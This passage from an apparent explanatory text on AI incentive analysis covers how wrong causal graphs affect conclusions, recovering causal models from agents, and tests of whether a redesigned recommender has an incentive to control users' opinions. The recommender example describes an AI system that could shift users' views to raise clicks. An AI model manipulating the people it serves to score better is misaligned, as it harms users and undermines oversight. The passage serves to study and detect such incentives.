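| One false arrow | −0.23 to 0.59 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
| Two false arrows | −0.35 to 0.67 | −0.32 to 0.64 |

Every range contains the true effect, but only the range from the true graph shows that the action helps. With even one false arrow, more data of the same kind would probably not show whether it does. The experiment did not include graphs with missing arrows, which are more dangerous because treating a variable as an instrument when it affects the outcome directly can produce a narrow range that excludes the true effect.

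When several graphs fit the data, an analyst can look for a conclusion that holds in all of them. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) applies this to *recourse*, advice about what someone could change to reverse an unfavourable decision. In its example of a mortgage applicant, an analyst can't tell from the data whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The smallest change that works under each graph fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works under either.

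Their largest simulation had 20 variables in a chain and 20 candidate graphs, one of which was true. They fitted a model for each graph to 128 observations and looked for advice to give 1,000 people.

| Rule | People who got advice | People for whom it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Advice must work in all 20 graphs | 341 | 251 |
| Advice must work in at least 16 of the 20 | 436 | 184 |

The relaxed rule gave advice to 95 more people than the strict rule but helped 67 fewer, because the true graph might be one of the four in which the advice could fail. All 436 pieces of advice passed a fresh check against the fitted models, but a model can be wrong even when its graph is right, and the strict rule's advice still failed for about a quarter of the people who received it. Both rules also assume that the true graph is among the candidates and that there are no hidden common causes.

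Missing and extra arrows have opposite effects in *root-cause analysis*, which compares data from before and after a fault to find which parts of a system changed. Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Conditional Independence* that any set of root causes that can explain the data under a sparse graph can also explain it under a denser one. In their example, the faults are in W and X. If the graph has too few arrows, the analyst must blame Z as well, because nothing else in that graph could explain the change in Z. If the graph has too many arrows, W alone can explain all the changes for some distributions, so the analyst may miss the fault in X.

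They tested their algorithm on 100 simulated systems with six observed and four hidden variables. Given the true graph, it identified all the root causes in 88% of systems in one run and 84% in another. The figure was 84% after they added 50% more arrows and hidden common causes to the graph, and 87% after they deleted half of the hidden common causes. Deleting half of both the arrows and the hidden common causes lowered it to 76%, the only statistically significant change.

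The choice of method can also depend on the graph. *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Huang, Le and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked methods that use causal graphs to choose experiments, and found that the methods' rankings could change substantially when the graphs were wrong.

The recourse result suggests that designers who can't tell which of several diagrams is right should accept a "no incentive" verdict only if it holds in all of them. For control incentives, they can often check this with one diagram that contains every candidate arrow, as long as it has no cycle. A verdict that holds in 80% of the diagrams doesn't have an 80% chance of being true, because the number of diagrams that fit the data has little to do with which one is right.

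Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment for incentives. Researchers would train agents in environments with known diagrams, add and delete arrows in the analyst's copy, and count how often the resulting verdicts still predicted what the agents did. Without such results, it isn't clear how many errors a diagram can contain before a typical verdict becomes wrong.

### Taking the diagram from the agent

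Another option is to recover the diagram from the agent's behaviour. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that this is possible in principle for an agent that adapts well enough to changes in its environment.

The result covers *local interventions*, which fix or transform a variable without reference to any other variable, and random mixtures of these. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no further training. If it acts optimally after every such change, its choices are enough to identify the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables upstream of utility. This holds for almost all parameters, provided the best decision depends on the state of the environment.

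The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent can accept or decline a bet that pays 1 if Y = 1 and loses 1 if Y = 0. An experimenter wants to know the probability p that Y = 1 when X is set to 1. The experimenter tells the agent that Y will be forced to 0 with probability q, and that otherwise X will be set to 1. Accepting then has an expected value of

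$$2(1-q)p-1$$

An optimal agent accepts until the expected gain from accepting reaches zero, at q = 1 − 1/(2p). If the agent switches at q = 0.375, p must be 0.8, so the experimenter can find p without the agent having to describe its beliefs. The experimenter then repeats the procedure with X set to 0. If p is different, X affects Y.

Real agents are not optimal, so Richens and Everitt also allow for *regret*, the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best policy. For small regret δ, the error in the recovered probabilities is at most proportional to δ. In the betting example, an agent with regret up to 0.05 could switch slightly too early or too late, so the experimenter would know only that p was between about 0.76 and 0.84. If setting X to 0 changed p from 0.80 to 0.78, the experimenter could not detect the arrow. A diagram recovered from an imperfect agent may therefore miss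 weak arrows, as may one learned from limited data.

The theorem also excludes tasks in which the decision affects utility through the environment, so it covers the grade predictor but not the original recommender or any other system with a control incentive on part of its environment. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem can be extended, since they use the restriction mainly to simplify the proofs.

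A later theorem by Richens and colleagues (2025) covers agents whose actions do change their environment. It shows that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results, so it wouldn't help designers who had made a system myopic in order to remove an incentive. It also concerns the consequences of actions rather than the arrows among the variables that make up a state.

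Carey has three reservations about using the 2024 theorem in safety work. First, real AI systems can't respond well to every possible change in their environment, so they may not have a full causal model. Second, a system's causal knowledge may be spread across thousands or millions of weights, where designers can't easily read or change it. Third, the theorem recovers only what would happen under interventions, but the strength of a control incentive depends on combinations of events that can never occur together, which an agent has little reason to learn about.

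Richens and Everitt are more optimistic, and argue that designers can always extract a causal model from a sufficiently capable and robust controller. Their procedure needs to observe only the agent's choices, which partly answers the second reservation. But the experimenter must change every relevant variable, or convince the agent that the variable has changed. A recommender's designers, for example, can't reset their users' opinions at will.

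### Checking the redesigned recommender

Suppose a company wants to rely on the conclusion that its redesigned recommender has no incentive to control users' opinions. It would first list the missing arrows that the conclusion depends on. If the system's objective includes later rounds, at least three routes must be missing for the conclusion to hold.

| Absent route from influenced opinions | How it could exist after all |
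|---|---|
| To predicted clicks in the same round | The click model uses data from after the user saw the posts |
| To the opinion model in the next round | The company retrains the model on users the recommender has influenced |
| To the choice of click model | The company keeps whichever version leads to the most actual clicks |

The company can test the first route almost without statistics by recalculating the stored predictions from only the posts and the data recorded before the user saw them. If the click model uses nothing else and has no random component, the results will match the stored predictions exactly. The company can then replace the earlier data about a user with later data, keep everything else the same, and see whether the prediction changes. A change shows that the model would respond to influenced opinions if it received such data, so the company must make sure it never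 receives any. Reading the code is better still, because recalculating predictions covers only the cases someone tried.

To check the second and third routes, an investigator would need to find out which users supplied the training data and how the company chooses between versions. If the company retrains on influenced users, the arrow exists. To measure how much it matters, the company could show polarising posts to a random half of its users and neutral posts to the rest, retrain, and compare the predicted clicks for a fixed list of posts. It should keep the model's other inputs the same in both groups so that no other effect can offset the effect through opinions.

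This experiment is unlikely to provide enough reassurance. With 19,200 users in each group, it could measure the change in predicted clicks per post to within 0.01. Over 1,000 later posts, an effect of that size would add up to 10 clicks per user, far more than the difference in appeal between two posts. Narrowing the margin on that total to 0.1 clicks would take about 192 million users in each group. If all users share one model, each retraining counts as a single trial, however many users it involves.

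Removing the arrow is therefore more practical than measuring it. The company can freeze the opinion model or retrain it only on uninfluenced people. It can also choose between versions without looking at clicks from influenced users.

The company may not be able to control every route. For example, influenced users may talk to people who have never used the site, and those people may later supply training data. If each prediction is an average over training users, and at most 1% of them have been influenced in this way, the effect on a predicted click rate is at most 0.01. Over 1,000 later posts, that could still add up to 10 clicks, but if the objective counts only the next ten posts, the effect is at most 0.1 clicks.
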